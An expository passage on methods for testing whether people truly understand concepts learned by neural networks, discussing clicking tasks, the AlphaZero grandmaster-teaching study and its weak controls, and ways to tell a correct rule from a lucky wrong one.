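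The clicking task can detect understanding of this kind because participants can point to a feature they cannot name. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that foundation models may score low because they have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. A more ordinary explanation is that their features are spread over larger parts of the image. Across the six networks, clicking scores were higher when a network's features were concentrated on small regions (rank correlation 0.91). A feature that fires over half a photograph is hard to point to even if it stands for something as familiar as "outdoors". We therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a concept is beyond human understanding or is a familiar one that the examples show badly.

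Teaching is a better test, and the best-known attempt is in chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human player. In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept directions that seemed to be missing from human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program using example positions. Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and solved new ones. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

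This experiment comes closer than any other here to testing whether people can use a learned concept, because the players had to find good moves with it. But four players are too few to show very much. If the lessons had no effect, and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Players may also have improved because they got used to the format, or because they learned that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves and started looking for them, without learning any particular concept. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that studied other positions.

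A researcher with only four grandmasters could still run a better test by using each player as their own control. Two would study concept A and two would study concept B, and then all four would solve new positions for both. General practice should help equally with both concepts, so a larger gain on the studied concept would suggest that the player had learned something specific to it. More positions per player would make each comparison more precise, but they would not show whether other grandmasters could learn the same thing. The existing study supports only the claim that the strongest human players may be able to learn some of the concepts AlphaZero has learned beyond human chess, even without words for them.

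The same procedure would work for a unit with no obvious label. People would study inputs alongside the unit's activations, practise with feedback, and then predict its activation on new inputs. If they succeeded, the researcher would know the unit tracks something people can learn to recognise, and could look for a name afterwards.

### The right answers for the wrong reason

A person can pass a prediction test using a rule different from the model's. Suppose the colleague believes that the email neuron fires on short personal messages. When an apology is paired with a random office message, the apology is usually also the short personal one, so he might be right on 90 per cent of the pairs. He would then score the same as someone who had correctly learned that the neuron responds to the wording of apologies.

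Pairing each apology with a thank-you note of the same length would bring him down to about 50 per cent. Pairing long apologies with short thank-you notes would reveal more, because he would choose wrongly nearly every time, and a score that far below chance would show which rule he is using. The people who solved trials by elimination in the 2026 control experiment were also using a rule other than the one the test was meant to measure, and the researchers detected it only because they had thought of it and included a condition to test for it. Asking people for their reasons can suggest such rules, but Wason's students show that people can describe the same wrong rule in several ways and believe they have changed their minds.

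The same problem arises in chess. A grandmaster may play AlphaZero's move because it wins a pawn five moves later, even though the program chose it to restrict the opponent's pieces. To separate the two reasons, a researcher needs positions in which winning a pawn and restricting the opponent's pieces require different moves.

Someone who predicts a unit's activation perfectly may still not know what the model does with it, which is the subject of claim (c). To test this, a researcher can extend the prediction test by telling people that she will hold the email neuron at zero, showing them two continuations of a message, and asking which one the altered model wrote. People who had read only "references to coffee" would probably have failed such a test on the feature that turned "coffin" into "casket".

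Tests that use only inputs cannot detect some differences between rules. Someone who thinks the triangle unit measures angles, when it actually compares sides, will predict every firing correctly. His mistake may start to matter when he tries to alter the network, because he will look for the parts that measure angles.
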